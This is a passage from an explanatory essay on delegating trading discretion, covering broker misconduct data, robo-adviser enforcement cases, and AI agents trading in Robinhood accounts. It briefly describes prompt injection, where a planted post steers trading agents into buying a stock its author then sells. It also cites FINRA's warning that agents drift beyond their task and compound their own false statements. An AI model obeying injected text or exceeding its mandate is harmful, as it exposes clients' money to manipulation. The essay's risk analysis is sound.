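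Counts of disciplinary cases also depend on how hard FINRA looks for violations. Its fines rose from $59 million in 2024 to $75 million in 2025, but a single $26 million fine against the brokerage Robinhood more than accounted for the increase, according to an analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland described in ThinkAdvisor (2026). Restitution to clients fell. An analysis quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) called the year's figures a "significant reining-in" of FINRA's enforcement. Fewer cases in such a year would be weak evidence that brokers were behaving better.

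### Brokers with a record of misconduct

The most thorough study of misconduct in the industry is *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, by Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016). They used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, to follow about 1.2 million people who were registered as brokers at some time between 2005 and 2015, many of whom were also investment advisers. BrokerCheck has 23 categories of disclosure, including personal bankruptcies and complaints that the firm rejected. They counted only six as misconduct, including settled client disputes, arbitration awards, final regulatory actions and departures from a firm after allegations.

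About 7 percent of the people in the data had at least one misconduct disclosure, and 0.6 percent received a new one in a typical year. Unauthorized activity appeared in 15.0 percent of these disclosures, compared with 21.3 percent for unsuitable investments, 17.7 percent for misrepresentation, and 2.6 percent for churning or excessive trading. At these rates, very roughly 1 in 1,100 brokers would receive a disclosure involving unauthorized activity each year (0.6 percent times 15 percent), though the category may include more than trades.

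Some brokers offend repeatedly. Of the currently registered brokers with a misconduct record, 27 percent had more than one disclosure. If misconduct were random, the figure would be about 2 percent. Brokers with a record were also about five times as likely as the average broker to receive a new disclosure. Some of these repeat disclosures could be double counting, because one bad trade might lead to a client settlement one year and a regulatory penalty the next. But nine years after a disclosure, the risk of a new one was still about 1.5 percent, more than twice the normal rate, which is hard to attribute to the original incident.

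About half of brokers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to move to firms that employed more people with misconduct records and were less likely to fire people for new misconduct. A broker who had used discretion without permission could therefore end up with a more tolerant employer. Egan and colleagues found similar patterns among investment advisers, who already owed clients a fiduciary duty, so a stricter legal duty alone may not solve the problem.

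The version that Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) published in the *Journal of Political Economy* kept the main findings and put the share of repeat offenders at about a third. The study's findings are consistent with research it cites by Dimmock and others, who found that fraud spreads between firms through brokers' career networks.

The 7 percent figure could be too high or too low. Firms sometimes settle weak claims to avoid the cost of fighting them, and the study counts those settlements as misconduct. But some misconduct goes undetected, and brokers can sometimes have disclosures removed from their records. Egan and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low. Undercounting is especially likely for trading on oral permission, because a client who agreed to it and made money has no reason to report it.

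Clients can look up a broker's record on BrokerCheck before giving any authority. This is worthwhile because the rate of repeat offending is high, but many may not know the database exists or how to read it. The study found that misconduct was more common at firms with retail clients and in counties with older and less educated populations, where clients may be least likely to check.

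## Software that holds trading discretion

A robo-adviser is an online investment service in which a computer program manages the client's account, often with little human contact. The program earns no commissions, so it has no motive of its own to trade too much or without permission. But people write and change its instructions and tell clients what it does. The main enforcement cases concern those people's mistakes and misconduct.

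### From questionnaire to trade

Suppose the client with $100,000 opens an account with a robo-adviser. The service usually works like this:

1. The client fills in an online questionnaire about age, income and goals, and perhaps about when they will need the money and how much they could bear to lose.
2. The program turns the answers into a risk score, say 6 out of 10.
3. Each score corresponds to a model portfolio, a ready-made mix of funds. A score of 6 might mean 60 percent in stock funds and 40 percent in bond funds, so the program buys $60,000 of one and $40,000 of the other.
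4. The program rebalances the account when the mix drifts too far, say by more than 5 percentage points. If the stock funds rise by 25 percent and the bond funds don't move, stocks make up $75,000 of $115,000, or 65 percent. The program sells $6,000 of stock funds and buys bond funds with the money.
5. If the client has turned on tax-loss selling (also called tax-loss harvesting), the program looks for funds that have fallen below their purchase price. Suppose the client paid $10,000 for a fund now worth $8,500. The program sells it and buys a very similar one, and the client can set the $1,500 loss against taxable gains.

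At a tax rate of 15 percent, the sale in the last step saves the client $225 that year. Part of this saving is only postponed tax, because the client paid less for the new fund and may owe more when selling it. US tax law also defers the loss if the client buys the same or a "substantially identical" security within 30 days of the sale (a wash sale), so the program must track the client's other purchases.

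The client agrees to all this in advance by accepting an advisory agreement online. The agreement gives discretion to a firm, typically a registered investment adviser, and the program carries out the firm's decisions. People use the word "robo-adviser" for both the firm and its software, but a program cannot be an agent in law. A client who loses money through a faulty program therefore has a claim against the firm.

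A program that follows fixed rules has less freedom on any one trade than a human adviser with the same mandate. Most of the judgment comes earlier, when people at the firm choose the funds, the cutoffs for each risk score and the rebalancing threshold. They may also override the program, for instance by halting trades in a market panic, and any of these decisions can affect every client at once.

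### Whether an automated service can be a fiduciary

On April 1, 2016, the office of William Galvin, the top securities regulator in Massachusetts, took the position that fully automated robo-advisers, as typically structured, "may be inherently unable to act as fiduciaries", according to Reuters' *Validity of robo advisers questioned by Massachusetts regulator* (2016). Insurance Journal (2016) reports that Galvin objected to firms that made too little effort to know their clients and declined most of the fiduciary duty. His office also thought that such an impersonal service might be unable to give properly personalized advice, according to NAPA, a trade group for retirement plan advisers. The policy applied only to firms registering with the state, which would judge each one individually.

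In February 2017, SEC staff took a different approach, treating robo-advisers as fiduciaries like any other registered adviser and suggesting ways for them to meet that duty (SEC, 2017). The guidance, which Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reproduces in full, covers disclosure, questionnaires and compliance.

The staff suggested that firms tell clients that an algorithm manages the account, what assumptions it relies on, and when people might override it. One example is a disclosure that the algorithm may rebalance the account without regard to market conditions. The staff also suggested that firms consider presenting the important points before clients sign up, since there may be no one to explain them.

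The staff was concerned that some robo-advisers relied entirely on questionnaires. If a client answered that they couldn't afford any loss and then asked for the highest possible growth, a human adviser would ask what they meant. The staff suggested that the program alert the client to the contradiction or flag it for someone at the firm. If a client picks a riskier portfolio than the one recommended, the firm should consider explaining why it thinks another would fit better.

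The staff suggested that, as part of compliance, firms test their code before and after putting it into use, supervise any outside developer, and tell clients about code changes that could materially affect their portfolios. Several later enforcement cases involved failures of this kind.

Galvin was right that a questionnaire misses whatever it doesn't ask about. A client with $20,000 of credit card debt at 20 percent interest should probably pay that off before buying funds, but a program whose questionnaire omits debt will invest the money anyway. The SEC staff answered that a firm must not imply it is providing a comprehensive financial plan if it isn't. This is consistent with the general rule that a client and adviser can agree on a narrow task, but that approach works less well for a client who doesn't know enough to see what the task leaves out.

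*Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?*, a note in the *Columbia Law Review*, rejects the argument that robo-advisers are structurally incapable of exercising enough care. It urges regulators to focus on loyalty, because a firm can build its existing conflicts of interest into the algorithm. This predicts the Schwab case well, though most of the other cases below had more to do with carelessness or concealment.

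### When the instructions differed from the promise

In its first enforcement actions against robo-advisers, the SEC (2018) charged two firms with making false statements. Wealthfront, which managed over $11 billion, had misdescribed its tax-loss selling. Hedgeable, a smaller firm, had advertised performance figures based on less than 4 percent of its client accounts, which had done better than average.

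From October 2012 to May 2016, Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their Wealthfront accounts to avoid any trade that might trigger a wash sale. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), nobody had programmed the software to do this. Wash sales could happen when the program rebalanced a portfolio or when a client asked for a trade. At least 31 percent of the accounts using the service had wash sales, but these made up only about 2.3 percent of the tax losses that the program harvested from 2014 to 2016.

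Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered improper retweets of clients' praise and undisclosed payments to bloggers for referrals. Like Schwab, Betterment and AXA Rosenberg, it settled without admitting or denying the findings. Wealthfront's mistake was to promise clients that its program worked differently than it did. Allowing an occasional wash sale can be sensible, since keeping the portfolio balanced may matter more than a small tax delay.

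Betterment, another large robo-adviser, made a similar mistake when it changed its program without updating its description. Until January 2016, the program generally scanned each account for losses every trading day. Betterment then split its clients into two groups and scanned them on alternate days because of limits on its overall trading volume. It didn't analyze how this would affect clients or tell them about the change, and its emails still described the service as working "every day". According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), about 25,000 clients lost roughly $1.9 million in potential tax benefits, or about $76 each.

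A second undisclosed limit affected clients who combined one of Betterment's own portfolios with one designed by an outside manager. If both used the same fund, selling it in one portfolio and buying it in the other could create a wash sale, so Betterment stopped the program from harvesting losses in some overlapping types of investment. The precaution was reasonable, but clients didn't know that combining portfolios could reduce their tax savings. At least 3,200 accounts lost about $1 million in total.

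In July 2018, without telling clients, Betterment also added a disclaimer to its contract that it did not guarantee how often it would harvest losses. Under the contract, the firm could make such changes without notice, and clients were expected to check the website for them. The SEC found that this breached the firm's fiduciary duty. Clients get little protection from a mandate that the adviser can change without their noticing.

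### Coding errors

Betterment's program also had two errors that turned off tax-loss selling for clients who had turned it on. One came from two databases that didn't connect properly, and the other affected joint trust accounts. Each lasted more than two and a half years. The errors affected only about 760 accounts, but at least 700 of those lost a total of $1.1 million. The average loss was nearly $1,600, about 20 times the average loss from the change in scanning.

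Clients had little chance of noticing the errors, because account statements do not show trades that a program should have made but didn't. Betterment found one error after an outside adviser asked about it and the other after a client did. It then told some clients that the first error might have cost them tax savings in 2018, although it had worked out that the error had lasted nearly three years.

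In July 2017 the firm had introduced a policy requiring its chief compliance officer, or someone that officer chose, to check whether software changes made its disclosures inaccurate. But the false statements about daily scanning remained until 2019. The SEC found that until 2021 the firm lacked adequate procedures for communication between the engineers who changed the program and the compliance staff who reviewed the descriptions of it.

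Betterment agreed to pay $9 million, all of it to be distributed to affected clients, according to the SEC (2023). Betterment (2023) said the problems amounted to less than 1 percent of all the losses it had harvested and that it expected the median payment to be under $100. Both figures are plausible, but the median is a poor measure of the effect on the few hundred clients for whom the service had not worked at all.

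A much more expensive error occurred at AXA Rosenberg, an institutional investment manager whose computer model made investment decisions largely without human involvement. One part, the risk model, estimated risk, and another, the optimizer, weighed risk against expected returns and recommended a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of the risk model. Some of its components sent the optimizer decimals and others percentages, and two programmers failed to make the optimizer convert them to the same scale. A risk of 5 percent sent as 0.05 would therefore have looked a hundred times too small.

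According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the error effectively removed "common factor" risks, such as owning too many companies in one industry, from the calculation. The firm ran simulations but had no one independently check the programmers' code. Clients noticed the effects and complained that their portfolios were performing badly and were too concentrated in certain industries.

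An employee found the error in June 2009 and wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and the model's creator, told colleagues to keep quiet about it and leave it until the next version. In October he told the board that he was not aware of significant mistakes in the model. Meanwhile the firm blamed its results on market volatility. Staff corrected the error between September and November, but the firm did not tell the SEC until March 2010, after learning that examiners were coming. It told clients in April.

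The error affected 608 of 1,421 portfolios and cost clients $217 million. AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay that amount and pay a $25 million penalty, while Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry, according to the SEC (2011). An honest firm could have made the same programming error in 2007, but would have corrected it and told clients in the summer of 2009.

### A conflict built into the portfolio

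Charles Schwab's robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, charged no advisory fee. It kept between 6 and 29.4 percent of each client's money in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

Clients read that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash and that the service sought optimal returns. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) describes internal analyses showing that, under most market conditions, the cash would make clients less money for the same amount of risk. The SEC's enforcement director said the amount was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

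If a client with $100,000 holds $10,000 in cash earning 0.5 percent while the portfolio's funds return 5 percent, the cash costs the client $450 a year in lost returns. An advisory fee of 0.45 percent would cost the same, but the client would see it on the statement. Schwab's defense, quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022), was that investors could choose to hold cash instead of paying a fee, and that it did not hide that it earned revenue. Some clients might well prefer that arrangement, but they could compare it with a fee only if they knew how much the cash was likely to cost them.

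Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million: about $52 million in profits and interest, and a $135 million penalty. The software had worked as intended, so testing the code would not have revealed the problem, which was a conflict of interest in how Schwab had decided on the cash allocation.

A robo-adviser can also act on a conflict of interest very quickly. On April 12, 2019, SoFi Wealth moved assets in about 20,000 accounts out of other companies' funds and into two new funds from its parent company. The SEC (2021) charged it with breaching its fiduciary duty. A broker without discretion would have had to recommend the new funds to each client and get approval before moving that client's assets.

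### Unauthorized changes to a model

Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, also makes investment decisions with computer models. By March 2019, its employees had recognized weaknesses in some of them, according to the SEC (2025). Staff could change the settings of models that were already trading clients' money. The firm did nothing until June 2022, when an employee accidentally overwrote the settings of several models (Global Trading, *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*). Colleagues reversed the changes before the market opened. Two Sigma then allowed only certain engineers access and required written requests for changes.

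These controls didn't stop one of the firm's modelers. Between November 2021 and August 2023, he changed settings in 14 live models, many of which he had developed or helped develop. The settings governed how much each model's predictions overlapped with those of the firm's other models. He made some changes undetected and submitted requests for others, knowing that nobody would seriously review the requests. The requests left a record but otherwise provided little more oversight than a client who agrees to every trade.

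Two Sigma repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also settled a separate charge about whistleblower protection. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) names the modeler as Jian Wu and accuses him of manipulating the models to obtain millions of dollars in pay. Federal prosecutors also charged Wu, and their *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* describes him as a fugitive. The allegations have not yet gone to trial.

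Clients could not have prevented this with a better mandate, because the firm's authority and the written limits on it stayed the same while one employee changed how the models used that authority. The firm had to protect clients by restricting access and having a second person who understood each change well enough to refuse it.

### Auto-trading and outside signals

In auto-trading, a third-party provider sends trading instructions directly to the client's brokerage account for immediate execution. The client might pay the provider a monthly fee and connect an account at an ordinary broker-dealer. When the provider decides to buy a security, its software sends an order to every connected account. The client has handed the choice of trades to the provider, though the money stays with a broker who gave no advice.

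Registered advisers can offer this service and owe their usual duties when they do. But FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* (2025) warns that a growing number of providers are not registered with the SEC or a state. Many advertise their services as risk-free or suitable for beginners, and some claim consistent returns of more than 10 percent a month. Such claims are hard to believe, because 10 percent a month would turn $100,000 into about $314,000 in a year, and a provider who could earn that would have little need for subscribers.

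Some providers falsely claim to partner with well-known brokers, or exaggerate their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. The trades may not suit the client's goals, and losses can build up before the client realizes any trading has happened. FINRA recommends looking up the provider on BrokerCheck and asking the broker directly whether any claimed partnership is real.

Sharing a password is particularly dangerous because, unlike the holder of a limited trading authorization, a provider with the client's login may be able to do anything the client can do online, including withdraw money.

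Auto-trading also makes scalping easy. A provider can buy a security, send a buy order for it to thousands of accounts, and sell into the demand it has created. An unregistered provider that does this may be breaking the law, but regulators have to find it before they can act.

### Who gains from automated advice

D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a tool that left the final decision to the client. A large brokerage in India offered clients a program that analyzed their shares and suggested a better-balanced portfolio. Clients could then approve all the trades together. The researchers compared clients' trading before and after adoption. They also compared clients who adopted the tool after a promotional phone call with clients the brokerage had called but not reached, since people who choose such a tool may differ from those who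 don't.

The tool mainly benefited clients who had held only a few stocks. They diversified more, their portfolios became less volatile, and their returns improved. Clients who already held more than ten stocks gained little diversification. They traded more after adopting the tool, but on average their investments did no better, so any extra commissions were probably wasted.

Clients of both kinds also became less prone to some common mistakes, such as selling winning shares too early and holding on to losing ones, though these habits did not disappear. Requiring approval can allow them to persist, because a client who can't bear to sell a losing share can decline the suggestion. But it also lets a client reject a trade that is wrong for reasons not reflected in the program's data.

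*Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) studied a large US service that combined automated management with human advisers. Clients who had managed their own money ended up with fewer individual stocks and more low-cost index funds. Their returns improved relative to the risk they took, mostly because they took less risk. Clients with little investment experience were among those who gained most. The human advisers may explain part of the improvement, so the results may not carry over to a service without them.

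*Robo Advisers and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) examines what happened when a major US robo-adviser cut its minimum deposit from $5,000 to $500. More middle-class investors joined, but poorer households did not. At a fee of 0.25 percent, a $500 account brings in $1.25 a year, which would not pay for a phone call to ask the client about a trade. Without an automated service, clients with accounts that small would usually have no adviser.

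## AI agents that trade in clients' brokerage accounts

A client of a robo-adviser gives discretion to a firm, and the firm is responsible for what its program does. Since May 27, 2026, clients of the online broker-dealer Robinhood have been able to let an AI agent of their choice trade for them. The agent may run on a model from a company that has never registered as a broker or adviser. Robinhood carries out the agent's orders but accepts no responsibility for its choices.

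### How Robinhood's Agentic Trading works

The service uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems operate external software. The first version was meant mainly for tech-savvy clients who already had agents, as Fortune (2026) reported on launch day.

Suppose the client with $100,000 already uses an AI agent and wants it to invest $5,000. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the client adds a Robinhood web address to the agent's settings, logs in, and opens a separate "Agentic account". The client then moves $5,000 into it.

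The agent can trade only in that account, but it can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the client's Robinhood accounts. This access is useful because an agent that saw only the $5,000 would not know that the client already owns $20,000 of X. The access also gives an AI company the client's financial records. In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) warns that the data then leaves its security environment and falls under the AI company's terms.

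Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools that agents could use in an early version of the service. Seven look up information, such as share prices or past orders. One simulates an order and returns any warnings, one places orders, and one cancels orders. None withdraws money, so the agent's authority resembles a limited trading authorization. This is much safer than giving an auto-trading provider the client's password.

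The client gets a phone notification of every trade and can follow the agent's gains and losses in the app. The client can disconnect the agent with one tap. The broker-dealer cuts the connection, so the client does not also have to tell a custodian, as they would after dismissing a human adviser. Disconnecting the agent does not sell what it has already bought.

At launch, agents were supposed to show clients a preview of an order "when appropriate". But a client could tell the agent to trade without asking, and would then learn of each trade only after it happened. Robinhood launched a credit card for agents the same day, with an optional setting that required the client to approve every purchase.

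The firmest limit on trading was therefore the money in the account. If the agent buys shares without borrowing, the client can lose at most $5,000, or 5 percent of the $100,000. This limit does not make the investments sensible, since the agent could put the whole $5,000 into one tiny mining company. The client can tell the agent to keep any one company below 10 percent, as a written mandate might, but the instruction works only if the agent follows it.

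### Agents inside the app

On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced a version that needs no outside agent. In the Robinhood app, the client names the agent, opens an agentic account and picks a model. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a demonstration in which the choices were two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic. Clients can also limit how much the agent trades at a time.

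In this version the client must approve each trade unless they turn approvals off. Turning them off in effect changes the account from non-discretionary to discretionary. A human broker would need the client's written authorization and the firm's written acceptance to make the same change.

Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which turns a strategy into a standing instruction. One suggested use is an overnight strategy that will "look for opportunities while you sleep". An agent that needs approval for a trade at 3 a.m. must wait, like the adviser whose client was on a flight. Clients who want overnight trading will therefore have a reason to turn approvals off, even though they are least able to notice a mistake while they are asleep.

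At first, agents could trade only shares. They can now also trade options and crypto, according to Finder, a comparison site that earns money from some of the firms it features. They still cannot place options orders that combine several contracts, or transfer or lend crypto. Finder also reports that the approval setting is not yet available to everyone who uses an outside agent. Clients without it can ask the agent to check with them first, but this protects them less than a control at the broker, which could block an order even if the agent ignored the request.

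Running an agent costs money too. Robinhood made one OpenAI model free until the end of 2026 and planned to charge for others by use. It also sells access to specialized data for $5 to $30 a month. A client with $5,000 in the account would pay $360 a year for a $30 monthly subscription, or 7.2 percent of the account, which is most of an average year's gain on US shares.

Robinhood clients had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July and over 150,000 by late September. Finder's latest figures are about 200,000 clients, less than 1 percent of Robinhood's roughly 29 million, and more than $1.6 billion of trades, or about $8,000 per client. Trading volume does not measure how much money clients have entrusted to agents, because an agent that buys and sells the same $1,000 four times produces $8,000 of trades.

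Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account across 150,000 accounts. Most of these uses are probably lookups, such as requests for a share price. The widely quoted figure is easy to mistake for a count of trades, and Roberts writes that agents are transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day.

eToro, Public, Coinbase and Webull also let clients connect their own agents, and Webull's service covers futures as well. SoFi's tool is more limited and carries out strategies that the client has already reviewed.

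### An AI agent and a human broker compared

Some of the instructions that Robinhood suggests leave the agent no discretion. One is to buy $100 of a named stock every time its price falls by 2 percent or more in a day. The client has chosen the security, whether to buy or sell it, the amount of each trade and the exact condition for trading. The client has not chosen the total, which depends on how often the price falls, though the $5,000 limits the agent to 50 purchases. Another suggestion is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry. This gives the agent full discretion, because it chooses every company and every amount.

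The table compares a human broker with discretion and an outside agent that trades without approvals.

| | Human broker with discretion | Outside AI agent at Robinhood |
|---|---|---|
| Who may choose the trades | An individual the client names in writing | Any compatible agent the client connects |
| How the account opens | A manager accepts it in writing | The client completes an online setup |
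| Who checks the orders | A supervisor approves each one and reviews the account | The client |
| Who bears the loss from a careless choice | The client may have a claim against the broker and the firm | The client, under Robinhood's terms |

Robinhood classifies the agentic account as self-directed, the usual type of account, in which clients make their own decisions. FINRA's Rule 3260 applies when a broker or its firm exercises discretion, and an agent supplied by the client is neither. Robinhood says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. The client has only the notifications in place of a supervisor's approval and review.

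Robinhood describes the product as a way to "automate investment decisions", yet tells clients that "all investment decisions are yours". The two statements are compatible because the second is about responsibility. Software can't be an agent in the legal sense, so a court may well treat its orders as the client's own. But if the agent buys shares overnight in companies the client has never heard of, the client did not decide to buy them in any ordinary sense.

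The client bears ordinary market losses whether the delegate is a human adviser or an AI agent, but who bears the loss can differ when the delegate is careless or ignores a limit. Suppose a client with $5,000 allows no more than 10 percent in any one company, and the delegate puts all of it into one company whose shares then fall by half. A human adviser who did this would have broken the mandate, and the client could claim most of the $2,500 loss. If an AI agent does it, Robinhood's terms leave the whole loss with the client.

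Robinhood's support staff can compare what the client asked the agent to do with what it did, and help to resolve disputes. A record of both would be useful evidence that the agent had ignored an instruction, but the client would still need someone to claim against.

### Who, if anyone, is the adviser

A client has the best chance of a claim if someone counts as an investment adviser, because an adviser owes a fiduciary duty that no contract can waive. Section 202(a)(11) of the Investment Advisers Act defines an adviser as a person who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. The definition also covers people who regularly issue analyses or reports on securities for pay. The agent cannot be an adviser because it is not a person, but the broker or the company that developed the model could be.

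**The broker.** According to Roberts, Robinhood's view is that hosting agents is not financial advice, and that a client who uses one is much like someone who asks the internet or a friend. The comparison is fair for an outside agent, because Robinhood does not choose the agent, may know little about it, and supplies only data and a way to place orders. If this made a broker an adviser, a broker that accepts orders from a client's own spreadsheet would seem to be one too.

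The comparison to a friend is much less convincing for agents inside the app. Robinhood selects the models on the menu, connects them, supplies their data through a monthly subscription, and advertises the result as a way to build strategies and trade automatically. Yet *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's product page for in-app agents, carries the same disclaimer about third-party agents that Robinhood does not supervise.

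The Act excludes brokers only if their advice is solely incidental to their brokerage business and they receive no special compensation for it. A broker offering an in-app agent could fail both conditions. If the agent runs the account month after month without approvals, its discretion looks like the "comprehensive and continuous" kind that the SEC regards as advisory. A charge for the agent that is separate from trading charges might also be special compensation. Robinhood can reply that it is charging for computing power and that the client sets the strategy. Even if Robinhood is right, the agent's suggestions might count as its own recommendations, which would be subject to Regulation Best Interest.

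Robinhood's group already includes a registered adviser, Robinhood Asset Management, which manages portfolios for clients. A client who gives it $5,000 to manage is owed a fiduciary duty, but in Robinhood's view the client is owed no such duty if they give the money to an AI agent in the group's app instead.

Read literally, the Investment Advisers Act's definition of an investment adviser fits the AI developer well, because its model recommends shares to a paying user after reading that user's holdings. The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications, but in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court tied that exclusion to impersonal advice, and advice based on one client's portfolio is personal. SEC staff guidance from 1987 also treats someone as being in the business of advising if they give specific advice on securities more than rarely, as a model with many millions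 of users surely does.

The argument against requiring the developer to register is that it sells a general tool. People also use the same subscription to write letters and plan holidays, and the developer may not know that a particular user has connected the model to a brokerage account. Registration would require the developer to learn each client's finances and monitor each portfolio, which makes little sense for a company that never agreed to manage one. A developer might respond by stopping its models from discussing shares at all, and clients who want help reading a company's accounts would lose that help.

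This objection is weaker for a company that takes a general model and sells it as a trading agent. Such a company has a narrow product, knows what its clients use it for, and charges them for investment decisions. It closely resembles an auto-trading provider, and registered advisers can already offer auto-trading.

**The client alone.** The client picks the model, writes the instructions, funds the account and decides whether to require approvals. Investors have long used tools such as automatic orders that sell a share when it falls to a set price, and nobody thinks those tools need an adviser. This seems right for an instruction like the $100 purchases after each fall, because the client has made the decision and the software only carries it out.

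It poorly describes what happens when a client asks an agent to find good investments. A client who could find them alone would have less need of the agent. The inexperienced heir who approved all 40 of a broker's recommendations would be no better at judging an agent's choices. The heir would also have no claim based on de facto control, because no broker would have recommended anything.

Whether someone should be treated as an adviser probably ought to depend on who offers the agent and how much the client lets it decide. The case for doing so is strongest when a company, whether the broker or another firm, sells an agent specifically to choose investments and lets it trade without approvals. It is weakest when a client uses a general-purpose model to carry out an exact rule. It is harder to judge when the client connects a general-purpose model to the account and the model picks the shares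 itself. The statute's wording suggests that the developer is the adviser, but the developer has the least connection with the account.

### The letter to the SEC

On June 23, 2026, Bill Foster, Brad Sherman, Stephen Lynch and four other members of the House of Representatives wrote to the SEC for its views on these issues (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026). They sent 13 questions to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins and requested written answers by July 31.

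The sixth question is whether a client's use of an outside agent changes or removes any of the broker's duties, including those under Regulation Best Interest. The seventh is when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer or adviser. Another is whether the SEC gave any broker or developer formal approval or guidance before the launch. The last is whether the SEC has enough legal authority to deal with the risks or needs Congress to act.

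The signatories note that AI developers have so far operated largely outside securities regulation. They encourage the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal, withdrawn in June 2025, on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. Because that proposal dealt with technology that firms use on their clients, it would apply more easily to a model a broker designed to encourage trading than to one the client brought from elsewhere.

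AI agents could harm the market as a whole if many of them have learned from similar data and react to the same news by selling at once. Suppose 20,000 agents each decide to sell $1,000 of the same stock one morning. The $20 million total would hardly affect a stock with billions of dollars in daily trading, but it would overwhelm one with $2 million. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to find little-known companies, whose shares are more likely to be thinly traded.

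The letter also asks about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in text that the system will read. An agent that reads news and social media for its client could find a post written to make it buy a particular stock. A human adviser can fall for a false rumor too, but one such post could reach thousands of agents within minutes. Whoever wrote it could buy the stock first and then sell it to them, much as a dishonest auto-trading provider can sell to its own subscribers.

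### Agents that firms use and agents that clients bring

Atkins had taken the position in May 2026 that firms are responsible for the AI tools they deploy. Though limited, this position is sound. For example, a human adviser who relies on a chatbot to pick shares still owes the client careful advice.

The position does not establish who is responsible for an outside agent, because the client, rather than Robinhood or the developer, deploys it. Robinhood provides only the connection, and the developer provides only the model. The principle applies more naturally to in-app agents, though Robinhood could still argue that it only offers the tool and that the client deploys it by turning it on.

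European regulators have also concentrated on firms. In 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates securities regulation in the EU, said that a firm's management remains responsible for its decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. Those rules already regulate discretionary management as a separate service, so a broker that offered its own agent and let it trade without the client approving each trade would probably be providing that service. If the client connects the agent instead, it is unclear, as in the United States, which firm, if any, is managing the account.

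FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report of December 9, 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). On January 27, 2026, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, published a post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, on how firms were starting to use agents. He invited firms to describe their own approach, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). The post creates no new requirements. FINRA says its rules are meant to be technology neutral, so a firm that uses an agent has to follow the same rules as before.

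FINRA's next oversight report came out on December 7, 2026. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that 25 percent of member firms told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The figure includes firms using tools that only summarize documents, so the share using agents may be much smaller. FINRA warned that agents can drift beyond their intended task and build on their own false statements, and that their actions can be hard to reconstruct afterwards. It suggests practices including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and narrow access to the firm's systems that excludes those for trading, payments or changes to accounts.

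FINRA therefore suggests that brokers keep their own agents away from trading, while clients' agents place orders through a broker every day. One reasonable argument for the difference is that a faulty agent inside a firm's trading system could damage thousands of accounts whose owners never agreed to the risk, whereas a client's agent can lose only what that client has set aside for it. Robinhood's design also follows some of FINRA's other suggestions, since it records the agent's trades and lets the client shut the agent off.

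But a firm has compliance staff who can read those logs and decide when to stop an agent, while a client may have only phone notifications after each trade. The separate account protects the rest of the client's savings well, as long as the client doesn't keep adding money to it. It doesn't protect a client who moves in the whole $100,000, and Robinhood has disclaimed any duty to ask whether that is wise.

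## Using the investment mandate as a model for AI agents

Suppose the owner of a dental clinic wants an AI agent to spend up to $10,000 on gloves, masks and cleaning products. Like an investor who gives an adviser discretion, the owner could sign a mandate with limits, keep the money in a separate account and have someone check the results. Engineers have built or designed equivalents for AI agents of most parts of this arrangement that software can enforce, but those that depend on a person or firm with something to lose are mostly missing.

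| Part of the investment arrangement | Equivalent for an AI agent | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Named delegate | A digital identity for the agent, linked to a person | Yes, in several competing designs |
| Written scope | Machine-readable limits on goods, sums and access | Yes, for limits that ordinary code can check |
| Expiry | An end date in the agent's credential, and a way to cancel it | Yes |
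| Acceptance by an accountable firm | A firm that agrees to answer for the agent's choices | Rarely; Robinhood, for one, disclaims this for trading agents |
| Review | Monitoring software, and a person who acts on its alerts | Partly |
| Separate custody | An intermediary that holds the money and passwords | Yes, in some systems |
| Records | Signed receipts and logs | Yes, but the agent's stated reasons may be wrong |
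| Duty of loyalty | A duty on the agent's provider not to favor itself or sellers | Only where the provider already owes one, as an investment adviser does |
| Sanctions | Damages, fines or bans for the people and firms behind the agent | Partly, under general law |

### Credentials for the user, the agent and the permission

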